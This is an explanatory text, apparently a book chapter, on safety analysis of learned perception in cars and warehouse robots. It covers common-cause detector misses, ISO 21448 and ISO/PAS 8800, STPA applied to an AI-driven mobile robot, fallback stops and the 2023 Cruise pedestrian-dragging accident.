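The arrangement of the gates in a fault tree matters as much as the numbers. In SMIRK, the camera component examines only objects that the radar has detected, so a miss by either sensor prevents braking. The two misses therefore go under an OR gate, and if each sensor missed once in 1,000 demands, the car would fail to brake about twice in 1,000. The benefit is that a false alarm from one sensor alone does not stop the car. Drawing one tree for missed pedestrians and another for ghost braking shows that a change that reduces one often increases the other.

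### When two detectors miss the same person

The multiplication in the first tree is valid only if the detectors fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of each detector's failures have a cause that disables both, such as mud on the windscreen in front of two cameras. The probability that both miss becomes

0.05 × 1/1,000 + (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 51/1,000,000.

This is about fifty times the figure for independent detectors, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. For the whole tree, the probability rises from 4 to about 54 in a million. Adding a third detector of the same kind would barely help if the mud covered that one too. If each detector were ten times as reliable but the shared proportion stayed at 5%, the joint failure rate would fall only by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100 for independent detectors.

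For parts such as pumps and cables, engineers can estimate the proportion of failures that are shared from experience. This is harder for two learned detectors, because they can share a weakness that has no physical location. If two teams train their models on the same collection of street images, both models are trained on few examples of any type of person who is rare in that collection. The teams may also start from the same pre-trained model, or give their image labelers the same instructions.

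A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *m* be the probability that a detector misses the person in a particular scene, and suppose that it is the same for both detectors. Even if the two results are independent within each scene, the probability that both miss, averaged over all scenes, is

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

The first term is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two average miss rates. The second is larger the more the scenes differ in difficulty. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 wears something that hardly appears in the training images, and that each detector misses half of these people but only one in 2,000 of everyone else. Each detector's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000. But both miss the unusually dressed person in a quarter of cases, so together they miss

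1/1,000 × 1/4 = 250/1,000,000

of all pedestrians, plus a negligible number of the others. That is 250 times the figure for independent detectors. A team that tests the detectors separately cannot discover this. It has to run both on the same scenes and count how often they miss together.

Tests of real cars suggest that the example is plausible. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports on trials of three 2023 models by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Each car drove at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing its path. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like those on a road worker's outfit, neither the Honda CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed down. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one.

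Two manufacturers' systems therefore had the same weakness. IIHS does not know why. The strips may have overwhelmed both cameras, so the trials are not evidence that the companies used similar training data. Putting both systems in one car would not have made a road worker any safer at night. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is usually a better second detector. A heat-sensing camera, for example, does not depend on how clothing reflects headlights, although it has trouble when the surroundings are as warm as a person.

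### Harm with every part working

IIHS reported no broken part in the Honda or the Mazda. The Honda had earned the rating "advanced" in the institute's earlier night-time test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. ISO 26262 does not deal well with harm that occurs when nothing is broken, because it defines a hazard as the result of malfunctioning behaviour. Koopman and Widen conclude that engineers who follow the standard implicitly assume that a car will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly.

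ISO (2022) acknowledges that assumption in a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). Its central concept is the *functional insufficiency*, a limit of the design or specification that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as setting too short a following distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range.

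An insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a specific circumstance, called a *triggering condition*, activates it. In the IIHS trials, the triggering condition was moving reflective strips lit by the headlights, and the performance insufficiency was the system's inability to recognise a person wearing them. As a result, the car did not brake. On a real road, this would lead to harm only if a person was in the way and the driver did not brake either. ISO gives an example of the opposite error, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway.

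Koopman and Widen describe an accident that fits these definitions. A robotaxi was following a bus with a joint in the middle. The robotaxi's software detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front half and ignored the rear half, which the robotaxi then hit. An FMEA of the sensors would not have revealed this danger, because the sensors had picked up the rear half.

Sometimes harm occurs only when two insufficiencies coincide. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers along a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention. The car has a camera to detect inattentive drivers, but a weakness in the camera keeps it from detecting this one. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as the driver's inattention here, but excludes deliberate attacks.

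Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show how a rating under ISO 26262 can hide an insufficiency. In their example, a car is on an ordinary road near a motorway. Its software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-free driving, a feature meant for motorways. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, so the function is QM and needs no special safety work. Under ISO 21448, however, the engineers must assess the remaining risk, because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

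Abbaspour and colleagues establish that a QM label does not show whether a learned component works well enough. They do not measure how often the error would occur, and they assume for their example that the risk is too high. A defender of the older rating could therefore reply that low exposure is a good reason to spend less effort. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that any learned component used for perception needs a SOTIF assessment whatever its rating. That seems right, since the assessment may well show that the risk is acceptable.

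### Shrinking the hazardous areas

ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios that a car could meet into four areas. The examples here are for automatic braking.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person in dark clothes on a lit crossing, for whom the car brakes | Area 2: a person with reflective strips at night, for whom the car does not brake |
| Unknown | Area 4: a situation that nobody has considered and the car handles well | Area 3: a situation that nobody has considered and the car handles badly |

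Developers aim to make areas 2 and 3 small enough. They begin with the specification, identify hazards, and search for insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. If the risk is too high, they modify the function, which moves scenarios from area 2 to area 1. They then test the known scenarios to check that the modification worked. Separately, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, track tests and long drives. Each one they find moves from area 3 to area 2, and the cycle starts again. The known hazardous area therefore grows for a while after a discovery, which does not mean the car has become more dangerous.

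To address the problem with reflective strips, developers could add images of road workers to the training data or fit another type of sensor. ISO also lists restricting when a function may operate as an option. This works for a driverless taxi, which its operator can keep off unlit roads, but not for emergency braking in a car with a driver, because switching the braking function off at night would leave the pedestrian no better protected.

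Area 3 is the hard part because nobody can list what is in it. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but rely on statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Conditions can also combine in ways that are hard to predict. In the IIHS trials with the dummy dressed in white, the Honda did not slow at all on an unlit road. It reduced its speed by an average of 95% when the crossing was lit at 10 lux, but by only 62% at 20 lux, the level the US government recommends. An engineer who had tested the first two conditions would probably have expected the car to slow at least as much at 20 lux as at 10.

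Automated searches can help find hazards. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a language model on a laptop to write unusual scenarios for a simulated robot. A second model criticises each scenario, and the simulation results guide the next round. In simulation, their method uncovered more hazards than the baseline methods. But a simulator contains only the effects that somebody has programmed into it. If it does not reproduce how reflective strips appear to a camera, running more scenarios will not expose that weakness.

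Koopman and Widen raise the more basic objection that ISO 21448 still depends on developers being able to write a complete enough specification before the car goes into service. They also note that it concentrates on crashes, whereas robotaxis have caused other problems, such as obstructing fire crews. Both points are fair, but ISO 21448 at least requires developers to look for gaps in the specification, and it has a chapter on monitoring cars after release.

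### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

An engineer may know that a detector misses people in reflective clothing and still not know what to change, because there is no faulty line of code. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses this situation. It supplements the two older standards, deals mainly with machine learning, and covers harm from a learned component's inadequate outputs as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) recommends that a team first decide which parts of a function stay under ISO 26262. For automatic braking, the trained detector would fall under ISO/PAS 8800, but the brake hydraulics would not.

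The main addition is a path from a hazard to the training data. Developers turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, and then turn those into requirements for the dataset. They must be able to trace the links in both directions. "Brake for road workers at night" might become a maximum miss rate for people in reflective clothing, and then a minimum number of such people in the training and test images. If somebody later deletes those images, developers can follow the link back to the safety requirement that has lost its support. ISO also includes a safety analysis of the dataset, in which developers look for gaps that could lead to dangerous errors.

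Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for software that determines whether a car is on a suitable road. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second. These numbers are illustrative but specific enough to test. The confidence rule doesn't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

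SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images has a similar limit. Borg and colleagues added it to prevent ghost braking, and it makes sense when the detector has mistaken a strange object for a person. But a real person who looks unlike anyone in the training data might also fail the check, and then the car would not brake. Developers have to test the check against both hazards, because reducing one can increase the other.

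Hodge and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more serious criticism. Developers must translate the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the learned component before they can use ISO/PAS 8800, but the paper argues that the older standards do not provide that translation for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Someone still has to work out how many accidents per million kilometres follow from a 1% miss rate.

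*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for the further problems that language models raise in vehicles. Two of the most pressing are that models can respond slowly and that their goals may not match what people want. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to whether the goals match. ISO has marked that document for revision and plans a series of full standards on the subject. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms.

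### Why brakes still need failure analysis

Defenders of the older methods argue that a company should not put all its effort into learned components and their blind spots, because a car with perfect perception still needs brakes, power and working sensors. In the fault tree for two detectors, the brakes and the power supply together fail three times in a million demands, so improving the detectors cannot bring the total failure rate below that figure. ISO 21448 does not replace the older methods, because ISO explicitly leaves hardware and software faults to ISO 26262.

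Failure-based methods also suit physical parts well. Brake pumps of the same design wear out in similar ways, so engineers can reasonably estimate how often they fail from bench tests and warranty returns. The list of ways a pump can fail is short enough for a team to go through. Nobody has a comparable list for a pedestrian detector, and its miss rate changes with the street and the season. The numbers in a fault tree are therefore more reliable for the pump than for the detector.

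The two kinds of analysis also have to be combined, because a fault and an insufficiency can cause an accident together. Starship blamed both for the Tallinn crash. An FMEA could have identified the defective light sensor, and a SOTIF analysis could have identified the lit billboard. If separate teams had done the two analyses, each might have judged its own problem tolerable. The FMEA team might have relied on the robot's other ways of recognising a red light, and the SOTIF team on the sensor, which would normally make up for the billboard. A fault tree with both causes under one AND gate would have shown that each team was relying on something the other had found unreliable.

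## Finding unsafe commands: STPA worked through on a warehouse robot

In Tallinn, the defective light sensor and the lit billboard mattered because they seem to have led to a command to go. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) focuses on such commands. Analysts list the commands that people and computers can give within a system, work out when each would be dangerous, and look for what could cause the dangerous ones. Leveson developed the method, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in a handbook for engineers.

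### Accidents as a loss of control

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP, short for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. FMEA and fault trees mostly treat an accident as the result of failures, which engineers can prevent with better parts or backups. In STAMP, an accident happens because the system's controls, which can include a computer, an interlock, a driver, a maintenance schedule or a law, did not keep it within safe limits. Broken parts are only one of several ways to lose control.

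Leveson and Thomas describe Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. One pilot had orders to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. The software had a feature that substituted another missile if the selected one was badly positioned. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. The pilot had followed the plan and the software had worked as its designers intended, but apparently nobody knew about the feature. An engineer listing the ways the missile, launcher and computer could fail would have had little reason to include this scenario.

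Almost any accident can count as a loss of control, so it is hard to imagine one that would prove STAMP wrong. That is a weakness in a scientific theory, but it matters less for engineers, who use STAMP mainly to generate questions about a design.

### The four steps

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything that matters to the people concerned, from a death to a failed delivery. They then list the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. They leave out any state the system has to be in to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight". Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analysts then rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. For example, "aircraft come too close to each other" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

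In step 2, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, with each controller above the things it controls. Arrows pointing down show commands a controller can send, which may not be obeyed, and arrows pointing up show feedback. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the information it needs.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a given context. The analysts go through the commands and consider four ways in which each could be unsafe:

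| Type | Example for a mobile robot |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No stop command, although a worker is in the robot's path |
| The controller gives the command when it is dangerous | A command to turn into an aisle where somebody is kneeling |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A command to move again while a worker is still 0.8 metres away |
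| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the robot has stopped |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types of unsafe command provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst can still miss a context in which a command is unsafe. The table prompts the analyst to ask when a missing stop command would be dangerous, but the analyst has to think of cases such as a person kneeling in the aisle.

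In step 4, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a correct command might have no effect, for example because a radio message gets lost or the floor is wet. They use these scenarios to write requirements.

STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard already exists. The safeguard might fail, and ideally the analysis begins before anyone has designed it. The disadvantage is that the list is long and has no probabilities to rank it by. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, therefore suggests scoring the results to find the most critical ones. Berger also finds the handbook rather vague about the fourth step, which produces most of the requirements.

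### When a controller has the wrong picture

Many loss scenarios involve a faulty *process model*, which is a controller's representation of the state of the thing it controls. This can be a person's mental picture or data stored in a computer, such as a value that means "the aircraft has landed". A controller's commands depend on its process model, so even a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command if the model is wrong.

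A process model can be wrong because feedback is false, late, missing or never designed into the system, or because the controller misinterprets correct feedback. Leveson and Thomas illustrate misinterpretation with an aircraft's automatic brakes. During anti-skid braking, the wheels can stop turning for a moment while the aircraft is still sliding. The sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero, but the brake controller registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake, even though no sensor or brake has failed.

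In a 2012 accident in Moscow, the software and the pilots both had wrong process models. A Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without their signal, the software continued to block the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, as it was designed to do in flight. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. Mars Polar Lander's software made the opposite error when it stored the touchdown signal too early, registering a landing that had not happened.

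Designers can have wrong process models too. In Berger's example, designers consider it safe for an autonomous vehicle to drive at 30 km/h in an area closed to people. When bad weather makes the road slippery, the vehicle needs more distance to brake and may crash even though none of its parts has failed.

### An AI-driven robot among warehouse workers

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies all four steps of STPA to a robot that carries stock between storage and picking stations. Negri leads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics and presented the analysis at an MIT workshop in March 2026.

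The robot operates around the clock at up to 2.0 metres per second, in a space it shares with pickers, maintenance staff and supervisors. A laser scanner measures distances of up to 25 metres in all directions 30 times a second, and a depth camera faces forward. A neural network with 180 million parameters combines their data into an estimate of the scene. A path planner chooses the route, and a motion controller issues the commands to stop, slow down and move. A simple safety check can trigger an emergency stop if something is too close.

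For the analysis, Negri assumes that this baseline robot cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs or slow down in proportion to the risk, and that its human operator sees only periodic logs. These assumptions may not describe any robot that Amazon uses.

The analysis covers three losses: injury or death of a worker, damage to the warehouse, and interrupted operations. Two of its constraints protect workers directly. The robot must always be farther from any person than its braking distance, and it must slow to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and to 0.5 within one metre. Negri identifies nine unsafe control actions, describes nine scenarios that could cause them, and derives eight safety requirements. Two of the chains look like this:

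| Step | Yellow vests | A larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A worker is injured or killed | A worker is injured or killed |
| Hazard | The robot touches a worker or comes very close | The robot touches a worker or comes very close |
| Constraint | Stay farther from people than the braking distance | Stay farther from people than the braking distance |
| Unsafe control action | No stop command with a person within braking distance | The stop command comes too late |
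| Scenario | Staff wear yellow vests, which the training data did not cover | The fleet grows from 20 robots to 50, and latency rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds |
| Requirement | Detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios | Issue the stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting the person in 95% of cases, and always within 150 |

An analyst can trace these chains because the robot has separate parts for perception, planning and motion. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) consider a delivery drone in which one trained network converts sensor readings directly into movements, with no separate decisions for an analyst to examine. They therefore divide the flight into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and test the network in each phase with noisy sensors, slow motors, fog or wind. This is a reasonable substitute, but it covers only the disturbances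 that somebody has chosen to test. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot provide formal guarantees for such networks.

### The worker in the yellow vest

Suppose a maintenance worker in a yellow vest is standing in an aisle. The laser scanner and the camera both work, but the network's training data included nobody dressed like this, so it classifies the worker as something else, possibly with high confidence. Because the robot's process model now contains no person, the motion controller does not command a stop, even though its rule to stop for people within braking distance is correct. The STPA scenario traces the error from the misclassification to the missing stop command, and it specifies the clothing, which an FMEA entry for the network would probably omit.

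Negri does not report an accident of this kind, but the IIHS trials make it plausible. They also show that the effect of clothing varies between systems. The Honda did not slow for a dummy in a reflective jacket in any lighting condition tested. In the dark, the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes. A warehouse operator therefore cannot assume that a vest is harmless just because another company's detector recognises it.

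A safeguard that does not need to recognise people could break the chain. *Safety functions overview*, from the Danish warehouse-robot maker MiR, describes laser scanners that stop the robot when any unexpected object enters a protective field around it, so the colour of a worker's vest should make little difference. MiR puts the rate of dangerous failures of this function at 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 1.4 million hours. Such scanners have blind spots. On the robot described in OMRON's data sheet *HD-1500*, they scan a horizontal plane 181 millimetres above the floor, so they could detect a worker's legs but not an arm reaching in from the side. OMRON offers extra lasers that scan vertically.

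Negri's baseline robot also has its proximity check, but it is unclear from the presentation whether the check uses raw laser distances or the network's output. The robot might well stop for the worker in the vest if the check uses laser distances, but a check based on the network's output would share the network's mistake.

### Fifty robots where there used to be twenty

In the other chain, the network recognises the worker but the stop command comes too late. The distance a robot needs to stop is

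d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is its braking rate. The first term is the distance it covers at full speed during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same model for robots that work near people.

At 2.0 metres per second, the robot travels 2.0 × 0.022 ≈ 0.04 metres during the original delay and 2.0 × 0.180 = 0.36 metres during the longer one. Negri gives no braking rate, so the calculations here assume 1 metre per second squared. This is close to the acceleration limit of 0.9 for OMRON's robot, which can carry 1,500 kilograms. An emergency stop may be harsher than normal driving, so the table also shows results for a braking rate of 2.

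| | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while braking | 2.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Total with a delay of 22 ms | 2.04 m | 1.04 m |
| Total with a delay of 180 ms | 2.36 m | 1.36 m |

The extra 0.32 metres may seem small. But suppose that engineers set the robot to brake for people 2.04 metres away when the fleet had 20 robots, and a worker is standing still at exactly that distance. With the longer delay, the robot is still moving when it reaches the worker, at

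√(2 × 1 × 0.316) ≈ 0.8 metres per second.

MiR's *Test braking distance* recommends that a robot stop at least 215 millimetres short of a test object, or 65 millimetres if staff wear safety shoes. With the extra delay, a robot that had stopped exactly 215 millimetres short would need about 100 millimetres more than the space available. In MiR's test, a person drives one robot with a joystick, so the test would not reveal a delay that appears only when 50 robots are running. It does reveal other problems that a software test would miss, because heavy loads, slopes and slippery floors all lengthen the braking distance.

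The separation must also allow for people's movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula that assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. With braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot takes about two seconds to stop, and a worker walking towards it covers more than three metres in that time. The necessary separation, counting both movements, is about 5.3 metres with the short delay and 5.8 metres with the long one. A constraint that compares the distance to a person with the robot's braking distance alone is therefore too weak when that person is walking towards the robot. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) also allows for errors in the measured positions.

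Engineers could make the protective field larger, but people would then enter it more often just by walking past, and each time the robot would have to stop and restart. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) explains this problem for robots at fixed workstations. Engineers could also lower the robot's speed. With a delay of 180 milliseconds and the same braking rate, a robot travelling at 1.85 metres per second stops within the original 2.04 metres. A speed reduction of less than 8% would compensate for the whole delay because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

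Some details of Negri's scenario are unclear. The design allows at most 40 robots in a zone, so having 50 would already break a rule. Enforcing that limit might not be enough, because if latency rose linearly from 22 milliseconds at 20 robots to 180 at 50, it would pass 100 milliseconds at about 35 robots. Real systems often slow down more abruptly as they approach overload, so the true number could be higher and would need to be measured. Negri also does not explain why a larger fleet would slow down a robot that does its safety calculations on board. Perhaps the network has more moving objects to track. Another scenario suggests this, with a total delay of 116 milliseconds among 15 people and only eight robots, even though every component is within its own limit.

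The requirement that Negri derives from this chain measures time only from when the robot detects a person within braking distance. By then, even an immediate stop command would be too late to keep the robot from reaching that person's position, and the requirement doesn't cover any delay before detection. Negri says the baseline motion controller meets the 100-millisecond limit because it runs on dedicated real-time hardware. That may be true, but Negri's own table of unsafe control actions attributes the late stop to latency in the AI. A better requirement would limit the total time from a person's appearance in the sensors' view to the start of braking, with the largest permitted fleet running.

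### A supervisor above the controller

The analysis led Negri to propose a *runtime safety supervisor*, a new controller between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It has three parts:

- A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual changes in the data, slow processing and failing sensors.
- A state predictor uses a virtual model to estimate the risk a short time ahead.
- A decision engine can change the robot's operating mode, limit its speed or trigger an emergency stop.

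The supervisor also replaces an unreliable message channel. The receiver must acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, or the sender repeats it up to three times. Human operators get live figures on detection, delays and interventions instead of periodic logs.

If the monitor flagged the worker's vest as unfamiliar, the robot would have to slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. Slowing down is usually the safer choice in a warehouse, so this response is better than the one in SMIRK, the research system in which an unfamiliar image could keep a car from braking. However, a robot that slows evenly from 2.0 to 0.5 metres per second over two seconds still travels 2.5 metres. The rule would help a worker whose vest the monitor flags from ten metres away, but not one who steps out from behind a shelf two metres ahead. The monitor might also miss the vest, because an image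 of a familiar aisle may look normal overall even with one unfamiliar garment in it.

For the larger fleet, the supervisor could address the problem well by reducing the robot's speed as the delay grows. The monitor already measures latency, but the requirement to slow down applies to unfamiliar inputs, drift and degradation, and does not explicitly include slow responses from healthy components. The engineers should add that case to the requirement.

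A supervisor can also give unsafe commands. It might slow a robot too late, lift a restriction too soon, or brake one robot sharply in front of another. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains that analysts should repeat STPA whenever they add a controller, because the control structure has changed. Negri's requirements partly address this risk. At least 95% of safety interventions must succeed, which still allows one in 20 to fail, and fewer than 2% may create a new hazard. The supervisor also gets its information from the robot's own sensors, so a worker the sensors cannot detect is missing from its process model too. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that protective software of this kind works well against known hazards but has difficulty with behaviour its designers did not anticipate.

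### A thousand permitted misses

The supervisor was still a proposal when Negri presented it, with the analysis, design and simulation in progress. Negri says the architecture satisfies all eight requirements, but the field trials had no date yet, so this can only mean that some part of the design is meant to meet each one. Negri gives no measurements to support the figures in the scenarios, so they may be illustrative.

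The planned pilot of ten robots for 30 days could reveal many practical problems, but not the one that appears when a fleet grows from 20 robots to 50. It would also be too short to show another of Negri's scenarios, in which a change in lighting reduces the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The next planned trial, of 120 robots for six months, could test for both if enough robots worked close together and somebody recorded the lighting.

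The requirement for the yellow vests is a bigger problem. The network must detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, which allows it to miss 1,000. Negri says the baseline network reached this target through extensive training, but the analysis had found the problem with vests in that same network. The requirement sets only an overall test score, which could hide the specific danger found through STPA.

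Whether 1,000 misses are acceptable depends on facts that the percentage does not include. Still, no detector is perfect, and engineers need some numerical target. The 50,000 scenarios are supposed to cover the whole operational design domain, and the detector is not the only protection. A separate requirement is that the network detect people in at least 99% of cases when one type of sensor fails. Negri invited suggestions on how to validate requirements for AI.

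One such fact is which people the robot misses, as with the two person detectors that had the same recall. If people in yellow vests appear in 1,000 of the scenarios, a network that misses every one of them and makes no other mistakes scores exactly 98% and passes. Running more scenarios of the same kind would make the percentage more precise but would not show which people the network misses. Engineers would need to know how often each type of clothing, posture and lighting appears in the test and in the warehouse, and how the misses divide among them.

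They would also need to know how long each miss lasts and where the person is. At 30 scans a second, a robot moving at 2.0 metres per second travels about 7 centimetres between scans, so a miss in a single scan matters far less than one that lasts for the whole approach. The robot has time to recover from a miss at 20 metres but almost none at two metres.

Finally, engineers would need to know what happened after each miss, such as whether the laser check stopped the robot or the monitor slowed it down. Multiplying the 2% of missed hazards by the 5% of failed interventions gives one hazard in 1,000 getting past both, but this assumes the failures are independent, which they are not if the same unfamiliar clothing makes both the network and the monitor fail. If the scenarios are simulated, they would also have to check the results with real vests.

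A requirement that followed more directly from the scenario could set a maximum miss rate for people wearing each garment the warehouse issues, measured at distances where the robot still has room to stop. Another could require the robot to stop for any object in its path, whether or not the network recognises it. The warehouse could also forbid new work clothes until somebody has tested them with the robots. That rule applies to whoever buys the clothes, and an STPA control structure can include that person as a controller.

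## The two usual fallbacks: stopping the machine and calling on a person

Engineers will never think of every garment, posture and kind of lighting, so people who approve software usually ask what happens when it meets something it cannot handle. They tend to be told that the machine will stop if the software is unsure, and that a person will step in if the software makes a mistake. Both are *fallbacks*, or planned responses for when the automation cannot handle a situation.

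The claim that either fallback makes the machine safe needs its own hazard analysis. Stopping helps only if the software detects the problem, selects the right kind of stop, and leaves the machine where standing still is safer than moving. A person called on to help must be paying attention, understand the situation, and have enough time to act. Software tests give little evidence about most of these conditions.

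### Minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, an engineering body whose terms much of the industry uses, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name, and that SAE excludes safety from the scope of the document that defines the term. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, quotes Arizona's version, in which a car reaches "a reasonably safe state" after its driving system fails. Under that wording, the fallback begins with a failure, so it is unclear whether it covers software that works as designed but has misjudged the scene.

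Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had several kinds of stop. The table lists three, from documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The dangers in the last column are illustrative examples.

| What still works | What the car does | When this could be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to pull over | Drives to a safe place at the side of the road and parks | Somebody is under the car or right beside it |
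| Mainly the backup driving functions | Slows gradually while steering out of junctions and similar places | Something is close ahead |
| None of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane | Fast traffic is close behind, or the lane crosses a railway |

"The car will stop" can therefore mean any of three manoeuvres, and each is wrong in some situations. After a collision, Cruise's software also had to choose between pulling the car over and leaving it where it was.

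### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and its left front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

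Most of these details come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to analyse the accident. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. But the speeds and times come largely from the car's own recordings, and Koopman, who is much more critical of Cruise, relies on the same figures.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculates that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact, and the car began to brake about half a second later. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman objects that the software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan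 and should have treated the collision in the next lane as a warning. The software had also let the car speed up by about 8 miles per hour while she was crossing in front of it, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

The timings support Koopman. Exponent estimates that braking to a halt from such speeds takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and the car had 2.9 seconds after the Nissan struck her. A human driver could spend most of that time reacting to something so unexpected, but a computer should not.

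### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. The fallback would have worked if the car had stayed there, but about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again with her underneath.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on who or what was involved, how severe the impact seemed, and which part of the car it affected. The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. Exponent found that the woman was by then so low and so close that the car's laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact. It would have commanded an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but instead it told the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled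 the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin, and the mismatch in wheel speeds eventually triggered another kind of stop. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

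Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident. In ISO 21448 terms, the cause was a functional insufficiency, and in STPA terms, a wrong process model led to an unsafe control action. The software had the woman's position wrong. Better recognition of people would not by itself have changed the response, because after a collision the software already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

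Koopman reports that people at Cruise called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". A hazard analysis does not require anyone to guess the whole sequence, and perhaps no analyst would have thought of a pedestrian whom another car throws into the robotaxi's lane. An analyst can start from the command to pull over after a collision and ask when it would hurt somebody. It obviously would if a person were under the car, however that person got there. This leads to the constraint that the car must not move until it is clear where everyone is. Koopman recommends such a rule, with a brief wait for remote staff to look at the scene. Exponent also acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

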